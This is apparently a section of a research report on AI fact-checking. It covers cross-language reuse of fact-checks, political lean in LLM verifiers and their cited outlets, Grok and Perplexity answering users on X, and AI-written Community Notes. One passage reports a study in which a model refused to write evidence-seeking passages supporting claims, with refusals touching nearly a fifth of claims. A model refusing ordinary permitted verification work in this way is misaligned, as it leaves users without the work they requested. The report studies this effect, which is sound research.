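None of these studies measures the effect of having few fact-checks. Pikuliak, Saju, Qazi and their colleagues used only claims that had already been fact-checked, so the low scores for Serbian and Arabic are not evidence that uneven coverage caused the errors.

A cleaner experiment would use the same claims in every language. Researchers could have people translate 1,000 fact-checked claims into Urdu, Swahili and Serbian, then test a verifier on each version with no fact-check, with a search, and with the correct fact-check supplied. Any difference between languages when the fact-check was supplied would come from the verifier's ability in each language. If the difference grew when the verifier had to search, the increase would come from matching claims to fact-checks.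 Measuring coverage would still require a random sample of claims in each language.

### Can one language's fact-checks serve another?

If false claims spread widely, English fact-checks could help many people who cannot read them. A verifier could find the English article and explain it in Urdu. Fact-checkers already make such connections. In MultiClaim, 4,212 of the 31,305 links join a post in one language to a fact-check in another.

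*The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) reports 1,070 debunks of claims that a member of the International Fact-Checking Network had already debunked, usually only in other languages. A search across languages could have saved much of that work.

The largest study of this overlap had less encouraging results. Quelle and colleagues collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and grouped those with very similar claims, focusing on March 2020 to March 2022. Only 11.7% of fact-checks covered a claim that another fact-check also covered, and about 34% of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language. Multiplying the two figures suggests that only about 4% of fact-checks had a counterpart in another language.

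That figure depends on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. With a slightly looser threshold, about 32% of fact-checks would have had a counterpart in some language, though more of the matches would have been wrong. *MultiClaimNet* (2025), which grouped claims by a different method, found that about half the groups in its largest dataset contained more than one language.

More importantly, Quelle and colleagues could count a claim as crossing languages only if someone had checked it in more than one language. If a rumour spreads from English to Urdu and only an English-language organisation checks it, the study would count the claim as existing only in English, even though the fact-check would help Urdu speakers. The 4% therefore probably understates how often a foreign fact-check would be useful, particularly for languages with few fact-checkers.

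The period studied has the opposite effect, making claims more likely to cross languages, because the same rumours spread worldwide during the pandemic. "Pfizer" was almost three times as common in repeated claims that crossed languages as in those that didn't, while "law" and "government" were only about half as common. Some claims also crossed languages within a single country. "Gandhi", "Rahul" and "Delhi" were frequent in multilingual groups, which suggests that many of these claims moved between the languages of India.

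About 81% of the repeated claims that crossed languages stayed within one language family. The Indo-European family includes English, Hindi, Urdu and Persian, so these claims may have spread beyond close relatives like Spanish and Portuguese. Speakers of languages outside that family, such as Turkish, Tamil or Swahili, may have less to gain.

Changes in wording seem to be a minor obstacle. Quelle and colleagues emphasise that claims change more when they cross languages, but each additional language lowered the similarity between a claim's two most different versions by only 0.002, compared with about 0.06 for each extra step in the chain of versions connecting them.

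Better matching can therefore bring many existing fact-checks on vaccines, wars and famous people to speakers of neglected languages. It will help much less with claims about a local tax or a new school rule, because fact-checkers in other countries have little reason to examine them.

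## Political lean that comes from the model or its search

A political skew in an AI verifier's verdicts, like a gap between languages, can have causes other than how fact-checkers select and rate claims. The model may have picked up a political preference in its general training, its searches may find one side's evidence more easily, or the search engine may rank one side's outlets higher.

Language models tend to lean left when researchers test their opinions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the votes models would cast with those of real parties, and finds the models left-leaning or centrist, with a negative bias toward right-wing conservative parties. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a test that put different politicians' names into the same sentences.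 Models rated the sentences as more positive when the politician named was left-leaning. But neither test had models judge whether a claim was true, and a model could prefer one party's policies and still judge the other party's statistics correctly.

### Searching for one side's evidence

Some verification programs use a language model to write an imaginary fact-check of the claim before they search. They then look for real documents that resemble this passage, which gives them more text to match than a single sentence would. If the passage treats the claim as false, it may lead the search towards evidence against the claim.

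*(Fact) Check Your Bias* tested this on 500 AVeriTeC claims with HerO, a verifier built from openly available models, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 throughout. The researchers first gave the model HerO's usual instruction, then told it to write passages that supported each claim, refuted it or treated it evenly. They kept the rest of the system the same.

The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to support them, but for only 2 when told to refute them. For example, it refused to write a passage arguing that 5G causes COVID-19. However, the system requested eight supporting passages for each claim, and the model refused only 214 of the 4,000, so the 94 affected claims lost an average of about two passages each.

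The instructions clearly changed which documents the searches found. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of documents by dividing the number in both by the number in either. The supporting and refuting searches had an overlap of 0.42. If the two sets were the same size, about 41% of the documents in each set were missing from the other. The balanced passages led to evidence more like that from the refuting passages, with an overlap of 0.56.

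The verdicts changed much less. With supporting passages, the share of claims that HerO labeled supported rose by 4 percentage points, or 20 claims, and the share labeled refuted fell by the same amount. With refuting or balanced passages, no category changed by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so more individual verdicts may have changed and cancelled out. The different documents may also have contained much the same information.

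The refusals would therefore have done little to skew this system's verdicts, and under HerO's usual instruction they affected only five claims. They could matter more in a verifier that searches for evidence on both sides, as the researchers recommend for controversial claims, because nearly a fifth of claims would then have fewer supporting passages. The researchers did not sort the claims by party, so the results do not show whether refusals hurt one party more than the other.

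### Loaded words

Political vocabulary may influence a verdict even without a search. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 930 pairs of German claims. To make each pair, they replaced one word in a claim with another that referred to the same thing but had different overtones, as if replacing "person seeking protection" with "economic refugee" in English. Two annotators removed pairs in which the swap changed the facts. Five annotators then marked whether the new word was further left or right, and whether either word was judgemental, like a German word for coal power plants that means "dirt slingers".

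Judgemental words made all six models more likely to call a claim false. Jakob and colleagues analysed social and economic topics separately and together, with two versions of the prompt. Judgemental wording had a statistically significant effect in 32 of the 33 resulting comparisons, while the political direction of the new word had a significant effect in only 6.

Those six results came from three models and differed in direction. Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 3.3 favoured left-leaning wording overall, but when prompted to judge objectively, it favoured right-leaning wording on economic topics.

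The political effects were also modest. The regression coefficient for Llama 3.3's overall lean was −0.23, so one step to the right on the researchers' scale multiplied the odds of a "true" verdict by e^−0.23 ≈ 0.80. That step would lower a claim's chance of being called true from 50% to about 44%.

Asking for objectivity did not remove the effect of judgemental words. It also made Llama 4 Maverick fail to give a valid answer to 92% of those prompts.

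PolBiX may have missed some political bias. The annotators often disagreed about which words were further left or right, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Most of them also held left-leaning economic views, and GPT-4o mini had suggested many of the word pairs. Jakob and colleagues warn that their results do not rule out political bias in the models.

It may be partly reasonable for judgemental words to change a verdict. The annotators treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but a careful reader could accept a claim about the first and reject the same claim about the second. Still, a verifier that penalises loaded language would reject more claims from whichever party used more of it, which would look like partisan bias. Developers could test for this by rewriting claims in neutral words and checking whether the verdicts change.

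### Which outlets models cite

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) looked for political lean in the news outlets that models cite. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, they gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 statements about American politics. They told the models whether each statement was true and asked them to prove or disprove it using ten named outlets, with headlines. The models then turned this material into a persuasive answer. The researchers repeated the process 160 times for each statement.

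The researchers classified four of the ten outlets as left-leaning, three as centrist and three as right-leaning. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. The list had one more left-leaning outlet than right-leaning ones, which is too small an imbalance to explain this pattern. Gemini's preference was much less clear, because 99.4% of its final answers named none of the ten outlets.

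Most of the articles seem not to have existed. The researchers searched a news database for the headlines and found nothing similar for 97% of ChatGPT's, 94% of Gemini's and 99% of Claude's. The models were therefore attaching the names of well-known outlets to invented articles. Their choices may show which outlets they associate with credibility, but not which evidence they would use in a real search. The choices also don't show whether the models would give slanted verdicts, because the researchers had supplied the verdicts.

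The 1,920 answers from each model make the experiment look larger than it is. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how it would answer a different one. Statisticians estimate the number of independent answers that repeated ones are worth with this formula:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per statement, and ρ is how strongly answers to the same statement resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,920 answers would be equivalent to 1,920 ÷ 80.5 ≈ 24 independent ones. The 12 statements covered only four topics (fuel, population, inflation and immigration), and other topics could have produced a different mix of outlets.

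*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used far more varied questions. Its data included about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where people compare answers from AI search systems. Of the 366,087 links in the answers, 9% led to news outlets. The table shows the political lean of those news links and, where a rating existed, the share that led to high-quality outlets. Nearly all the remaining news links led to centrist outlets.

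| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The imbalance remained after Yang controlled for the topic and purpose of the questions, most of which were not political. He could not tell from his data whether the imbalance came from the models, their search engines or the news available online. He notes that earlier audits of Google's ordinary search also found a left lean.

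Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. The AI services often chose different websites, and 37% of all the domains in the results appeared only in their answers. Yet they were no more politically neutral than the traditional engines, so part of the lean may come from the web or from conventional search rankings. The AI services also differed on the same queries. Gemini frequently cited far-left sources, while Grok had the lowest score for political neutrality, so the design of each service must also affect the lean.

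### Bias or reliability?

DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether the left-leaning mix of sources in their PolitiFact test was a bias or came from a preference for reliable outlets. Yang considers the imbalance in his own data a problem for democracy because users see few outlets from one side, even though most of the sources were of high quality.

The opposing argument is that if right-leaning outlets are less accurate on average, a politically balanced list would contain more errors. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, offer some support for this view. They asked three open models to rate 27 American news outlets, then compared the ratings with public surveys and with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets' politics and factual reporting. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of ratings put the outlets in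 the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

The models' credibility ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with the website's ratings, 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' and −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans'. Neves and colleagues argue that models may appear to lean left because they agree with experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers adapted their prompts to each source's rating scale, so the models rated factual reporting for the comparison with the website but trustworthiness for the comparison with the public. This may explain why the models' ratings agreed strongly with the website's but hardly at all with Independents', even though the website's and Independents' ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. The models may also have memorised the expert ratings. Explanations from two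 of the three models mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, which rates outlets' political lean.

The argument from reliability depends on who rates the outlets, and a few organisations supply most of the ratings. Yang's quality scores combine several lists, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and some compiled by professional fact-checkers and researchers. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) also judged models' ratings of news outlets against those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. If these raters are too harsh on right-leaning outlets, a model that follows them will repeat their bias and still appear to prefer quality. Where fact-checkers' judgements feed into the ratings, a verifier could inherit any bias the fact-checkers have, even if it reads none of their fact-checks.

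The measures of political lean are just as uncertain. Proma and colleagues classified the New York Times and CNN as left-leaning, but Yang classified both as centrist. His scores depend on which American Twitter users shared an outlet's articles, so even the Chinese news site Sina counts as left-leaning. His cut-off for "left-leaning" is −0.33, so PolitiFact, at −0.3, narrowly counts as centrist.

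Researchers could compare how often a system cites left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have equal reliability ratings and covered the same story. If it cited the left-leaning outlets more often, rated reliability could not explain the difference. Researchers could also test the ratings by having a politically mixed panel check randomly chosen articles with the outlets' names removed.

### Separating inherited lean from native lean

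The best way to tell whether a slanted verdict comes from the archive or the model is to change one at a time. Researchers would first need claims whose verdicts came from neither archive. They could then measure lean as the share of true claims favouring Republicans that a verifier wrongly rejects, minus the same share for true claims favouring Democrats.

Next, they would test at least two models with at least two archives. One archive might contain far more fact-checks of Republicans' false claims, and the other equal numbers for each party, with accurate verdicts in both. The results might look like this invented example, in percentage points:

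| | Lopsided archive | Balanced archive |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 1 |

Switching archives changes the lean by 5 points for either model, so that part is inherited from the archive. The difference between the models accounts for another 2 points with either archive. A 1-point lean remains even for Model 2 with the balanced archive, which could come from a bias that both models share or from harder claims on one side. If the archive affected one model more than the other, the difference between the two rows would vary by column.

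Because a model's search queries can change which documents it finds, researchers should run the test twice, once letting each model search and once giving both models the same documents. Even then, some of the "native" lean may have come from fact-checks in the training data. For example, models may treat loaded words as a sign of falsehood partly because fact-checks quote so many inflammatory false claims. To isolate that influence, developers would have to train the same model with and without fact-checks.

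No study here measures the political lean of different models using the same archive. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* kept the model and the document collection fixed and changed only the search passages. PolBiX compared models without any archive. DeVerna and colleagues gave many models the same archive, but measured agreement with PolitiFact, not political lean.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, came closest to keeping the model fixed while changing its sources. They built two fact-checking chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, compared with 85% to 91% and 80% to 86% for the right-leaning chatbot.

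The sources alone may not explain this difference, because the researchers also told each chatbot to express its side's principles. They asked both chatbots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and all the false headlines came from such sites, so access to the same fact-checks probably kept the chatbots' verdicts similar. The accuracy figures combine headlines that favoured each party, so they do not show which side the errors helped.

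### How readers respond to a partisan chatbot

He and colleagues built the chatbots mainly to study how people respond to them. Their two experiments involved 705 American adults, who rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first experiment, participants used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, they chose one chatbot for all eight.

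The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People tended to follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change in trust could have come from thinking about the headlines again. But that would not explain why trust moved in opposite directions depending on the chatbot's verdict.

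The chatbot's politics made little difference, so a partisan verifier could mislead its opponents as well as its supporters. In the first experiment, however, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the participant. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

People still preferred a chatbot that shared their political lean. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one even though it was somewhat less accurate.

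In the first experiment, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two thirds as much as wrongly calling them false, but in the second, trust rose slightly. If the first result holds more widely, a verifier that labels a claim "unverifiable" whenever it finds no fact-check could make people doubt true claims that fact-checkers never examined.

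## Grok and Perplexity on X, where users choose the claims

Fact-checkers or researchers chose the claims in nearly all the tests described so far, but on the social network X, users choose them, and no editor decides whether a post is important enough to check. Anyone who doubts a post can reply to it, tag a chatbot and ask "is this true?", and the chatbot answers publicly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, became available this way in March 2025, and the AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account.

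### Who asks, and about whose posts

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) set out to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They have revised the paper several times. According to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), the September 2026 version, which has five authors and the new title *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 requests. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported from an early version that "Is this true" was the most common message users sent Grok in its first six months on X.

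In the February 2026 version, fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of interactions with the chatbots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats Perplexity. Rand, summarising the early results, put the difference at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity.

Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request. Users who doubted both parties equally would have produced the same result if Republicans' posts reached twice as many people, so the difference may not mean that people found Republicans less believable.

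Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact rated Republicans more harshly because of how its editors picked statements. But the same pattern appeared on X, where users of both parties chose the claims, so it does not depend on editors' choices.

Users' choices could still introduce selection bias. If they asked about Republicans' wildest posts and Democrats' more ordinary ones, Republicans would look less accurate than they are. Grok and Perplexity can also find and use published fact-checks, so their verdicts are not independent of fact-checkers.

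Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check shifted participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a chatbot's politics made little difference to how much people followed it, but those chatbots were not named after products people already had opinions about.

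### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To judge the chatbots' accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts users had asked about. In the latest version of their paper, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

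In the February version, which covered 100 posts, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4 in the later version, but more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. The later version covered only 188 posts, so a figure near 58% could easily be off by several points, and the result does not show that Grok is exactly as good as a human.

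The professionals' agreement was low, as was Grok's. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact hardly ever contradicted each other, but those organisations had chosen claims they thought they could settle, and editors had reviewed the verdicts. Posts that users pick may be vaguer, mix fact with opinion, or offer little evidence to check. Fact-checkers' freedom to skip such claims may therefore partly explain the very high agreement among published fact-checks.

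The comparison is a weak test of a chatbot when professionals agree so little. The two percentages could be almost equal even if fact-checkers disagreed mainly about borderline posts and Grok got some obvious ones wrong. The test does avoid one problem with the PolitiFact experiments, because the chatbots could not have copied ratings that the fact-checkers produced for the study.

The chatbots often disagreed with each other too. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. For 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answer can therefore tag the other and have a fair chance of getting a different one.

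### Half of the doubted posts were judged true

Professional fact-checkers publish few true verdicts. This may be because people mostly need help with false claims, or only because fact-checkers prefer to write about them. Wack and Warren studied which posts users ask about, using a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct" or "fact-check this". The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million in two months.

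They dropped requests about posts that had since disappeared and about replies to other posts, which left 29,294 posts. They then used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people checked its work on 100 answers. When both a person and Claude chose true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time, but Claude used "mixed" more often than the people did.

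Among the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Of the 19,042 posts given a verdict of true or false, it judged 51.4% true. In a collection from 39 professional fact-checking organisations, the equivalent figure was 8%.

Wisconsin Watch, a professional newsroom that gives yes-or-no answers to readers' questions, was a clear exception in that collection, rating 73.7% of its claims true. It is only one outlet, but its results suggest that the shortage of true verdicts elsewhere comes largely from how fact-checkers choose claims.

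A shortage of true claims inflates accuracy estimates for an AI verifier that is too quick to say "false". A program that called everything false would match 89% of PolitiFact's verdicts but only about half of Grok's.

### Evidence about demand, not truth

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's answers, which are sometimes wrong. A chatbot that answered at random would also rate about half of all posts true. Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity's search-based model, Sonar, judge 600 of the requests, 200 each from those Grok had rated true, false and mixed. They gave Sonar the post, its date and its author, but not Grok's answer.

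Sonar agreed with 149 of the 177 true verdicts that it could resolve, or 84.2%, and with 142 of the 178 false ones, or 79.8%. Random answers would have matched far less often. Wack and Warren then estimated what share of posts Sonar would have called true:

share true = p × a_T + (1 − p) × (1 − a_F)

Here p is the share that Grok called true, and a_T and a_F are Sonar's rates of agreement with Grok's true and false verdicts. This estimate counts every request separately, which lowers p to 46.9% because false posts attracted more questions. The result is 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 ≈ 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. Sonar disagreed with Grok on many posts, but the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

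The check shows that Grok's verdicts contain real information, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, because Grok and Perplexity both search the web and may rely on the same wrong page. Comparisons with human judgments are less favorable. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that in the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper, the chatbots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts deemed misleading by Community Notes, X's system for letting volunteers add corrections to posts. Wack and Warren found 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true. In 98 of those notes, volunteers said the post's central claim was false.

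Even perfect verdicts would not measure the share of posts on X that are true, because people do not ask about a random sample of posts. The researchers also lost 11.5% of the posts, which had been deleted, made private or removed. If users tend to delete posts that turn out to be false, the share of true posts among all those people asked about was lower than the share measured.

A question also doesn't always express doubt. Someone may already believe a post and want Grok to convince a sceptic, or may be mocking its author. Claude classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or not really questions. Removing these raised the share rated true only slightly, to 53.2%.

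The figure supports the conclusion that users ask for verification of accurate posts roughly as often as inaccurate ones. An archive made up mostly of false claims is therefore a poor match for their questions.

### Questions without notes

X displayed a Community Note on 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, but X shows a note publicly only after enough raters find it helpful. X also does not display notes that confirm a post. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note.

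Grok was also much faster than the volunteers, usually replying within about a minute. Volunteers typically wrote the first note on a post about half an hour after the first question, but displayed notes typically did not become public until 7.3 hours after that question. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one showing before anyone asked Grok.

An earlier study, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), found even less overlap. It covers 169,137 exchanges about 69,157 posts from Grok's first three months on X. Of these posts, 4.9% had received a note, displayed or not, but many of the exchanges were requests for jokes, pictures or general information. Among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, 10.0% had a note and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful, which is closer to Wack and Warren's result.

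Readers can also request a Community Note. At least one reader had done so for 11.2% of the posts, more than twice the share that received a note. The number of questions people asked Grok about a post did not predict whether anyone would request a note or whether the post would get a helpful one. Volunteers therefore do not seem to use questions to Grok to decide what to check.

Most of these posts would never have reached a fact-checker, so users' questions widen the range of claims that get an answer. But the median reply from Grok had only 44 views, while thousands or millions of people may have seen the original post.

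### Human corrections inside the answers

Users can ask Grok about any post, but Grok still has to find evidence for its answer, and it sometimes relies on people who have already checked the claim. *Grok Your Facts?*, by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, noted in 2025 that many replies from Grok and Perplexity cited fact-checkers, including BOOM itself.

The largest count comes from Factnameh, the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, users began asking Grok about footage from the war. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, an analysis by ASL19, the group behind Factnameh, found that Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the attack, 147 times on the first day of the war and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560 mentions in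 17 languages.

Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Some posts claimed that the footage came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly passed on that finding. The fact-check helped people who had doubted real footage, and it reached readers in languages that Factnameh, a small newsroom, does not publish in.

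Nearly two thirds of the 560 mentions came in the first two days, so they may reflect a few heavily discussed stories more than steady use of Factnameh's work. ASL19's count of how often Grok named the site also doesn't measure how often Grok's answers were correct. The total is small compared with the volume of questions. DFRLab, a group that studies online disinformation, found in its investigation *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) that Grok published nearly 130,000 posts in four days about an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran, in June 2025.

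DFRLab also examined Grok's answers to 312 questions about an AI-generated video, viewed 6.8 million times, of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers said the video showed real damage at the airport. The answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute, and some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

Grok began citing the note about a minute after the earliest known screenshot of it. It used the note 67 times to explain that the video was fake, although a few later answers still called it real. News reports about the war could also have improved Grok's answers, but the citations suggest that the note probably caused much of the improvement. In Full Fact's trial, Grok also corrected itself using newly published fact-checks.

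Without a fact-check, accurate reporting could even mislead Grok. When users asked about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok found reports of real strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. None of the reports was about the video, but Grok wrongly concluded from them that it was genuine.

Grok can also repeat human mistakes. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes a case in which Grok told users that a video from October 2025 was from 2017. Grok cited a proposed Community Note that was wrong and had not passed X's rating process. It gave the correct year two days later.

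Outsiders can't easily measure how often Grok depends on fact-checks. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and the rest gave no source. Fact-checkers are only some of the sources Grok names. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that it continued to rely on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

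Chatbots may also be reducing the supply of human corrections. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity for the next three, then compared the projection with the actual figures. Indicator reports that note requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes but did not claim that Grok caused it. A projection based on three months could miss a decline that would have happened anyway. If Grok did cause the drop, it is weakening a source that improves its answers.

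### What changes when users choose

Fact-checkers' archives are full of false claims because fact-checkers prefer to check them. Letting users choose the claims removes that preference, along with editors' judgement about who is important. The least popular fifth of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a median of 161 likes, and a fact-checker would rarely check a post with so few.

The selection of claims is still biased toward popular posts, because users can ask only about what they see. The table divides the sample into fifths by number of likes.

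| Posts users asked about | Median likes | Any note written | Note displayed | Judged true by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least liked fifth | 161 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% |
| Second | 1,400 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 53.0% |
| Third | 4,394 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 50.6% |
| Fourth | 11,151 | 22.2% | 5.4% | 49.8% |
| Most liked fifth | 36,039 | 34.4% | 6.2% | 49.1% |

Even posts in the middle fifth had thousands of likes, far more than most posts on X get. Volunteers favoured popular posts much more strongly than people asking Grok did, and wrote notes on about a third of the most liked posts and almost none of the least liked. Grok judged a similar share true at every level of popularity.

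Users also share fact-checkers' interest in politics and conflict. A keyword program sorted 17,188 of the posts into topics, and about half concerned either war and geopolitics or politics and government, while only 4% concerned health. The program somewhat exaggerates this gap because it broke ties in favour of topics higher on its list, and war and politics came first.

People write to Grok in a wider mix of languages than English-only studies suggest. Bobek and colleagues found that 48.9% of messages to Grok were in English, 6.3% in Hindi and 5.3% in Arabic. Hindi and Arabic each made up only 3% of the fact-checks collected by Saju and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Bobek and colleagues counted messages of every kind, but they suggest that Hindi and Arabic speakers ask for more verification than the archived fact-checks can supply.

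Letting users choose the claims introduces some new biases, because the selection now depends on who uses X, what its algorithm shows them, and which opponents they want to challenge. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once, while the most active 1% accounted for 8.6% of the messages. People who tagged it repeatedly were more likely to be looking for support in an argument.

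Users also choose how to phrase the question. The Quint, an Indian news site, described a dispute over a post comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Perplexity first confirmed the post, but answered differently when another user rephrased the question. Given a more detailed prompt, it said the comparison itself might be misleading. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a fact-checker would normally look for missing context without being asked.

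A system that checks only the claims users ask about will also miss falsehoods that nobody doubts. If everyone in a community believes a rumour about a vaccine, it may not occur to any of them to tag Grok. An editor who monitors public debate for harmful claims can still find that rumour.

The quality of the answers still varies. Two users can get equally fast replies about two posts even if Factnameh or Full Fact has investigated one and nobody has investigated the other. Fact-checkers no longer decide which questions get asked, but their choices affect how much evidence the chatbot can find.

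## Community Notes written by AI

Few people see Grok's replies on X, but every reader of a post can see a Community Note displayed under it. Volunteers wrote all of these notes until September 2025, when X began letting AI systems propose them too. By June 2026, AI was writing more than half of the notes X displayed, but volunteers' ratings still decided which ones appeared.

### How X decides which notes to display

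X, then called Twitter, began Community Notes as a US pilot in 2021 and extended it worldwide in 2023. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win every time. X instead fits a formula to the ratings, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, describe. In words, it is

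predicted rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + rater's leniency + (note's lean × rater's lean)

The three possible ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The program estimates each rater's lean from the ratings alone, by looking at who approves of the same notes. In the United States, these leans closely match the left-right divide. The program attributes approval from only one side to the note's lean, and X selects notes by the helpfulness score that remains.

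Suppose the baseline is 0.5, every rater's leniency is 0, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters have leans of −1 and +1. Nine left-leaning raters call note A helpful, and one right-leaning rater calls it not helpful. The formula fits these ratings if the note's lean is −0.5 and its helpfulness is 0, despite 90% approval. Each side gives note B an average rating of 0.8, so its lean is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.3. Note B therefore scores higher than note A with less approval overall. The real program also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

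Few notes pass this test. By March 2025, X had displayed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading, and 85% had never received a clear verdict. In the United States, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation passed, compared with 6% of those about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of those about Israel and Palestine. An accurate note will not appear if one side refuses to rate it helpful, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system fails by design to moderate the most polarising posts.

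Contributors can also write a note arguing that a post is not misleading, and 27% of notes do this. X never displays these notes publicly, and they serve only to persuade other contributors that no correction is needed. Readers therefore see even fewer verdicts of "true" in Community Notes than from fact-checkers.

### An AI writer competes with volunteers

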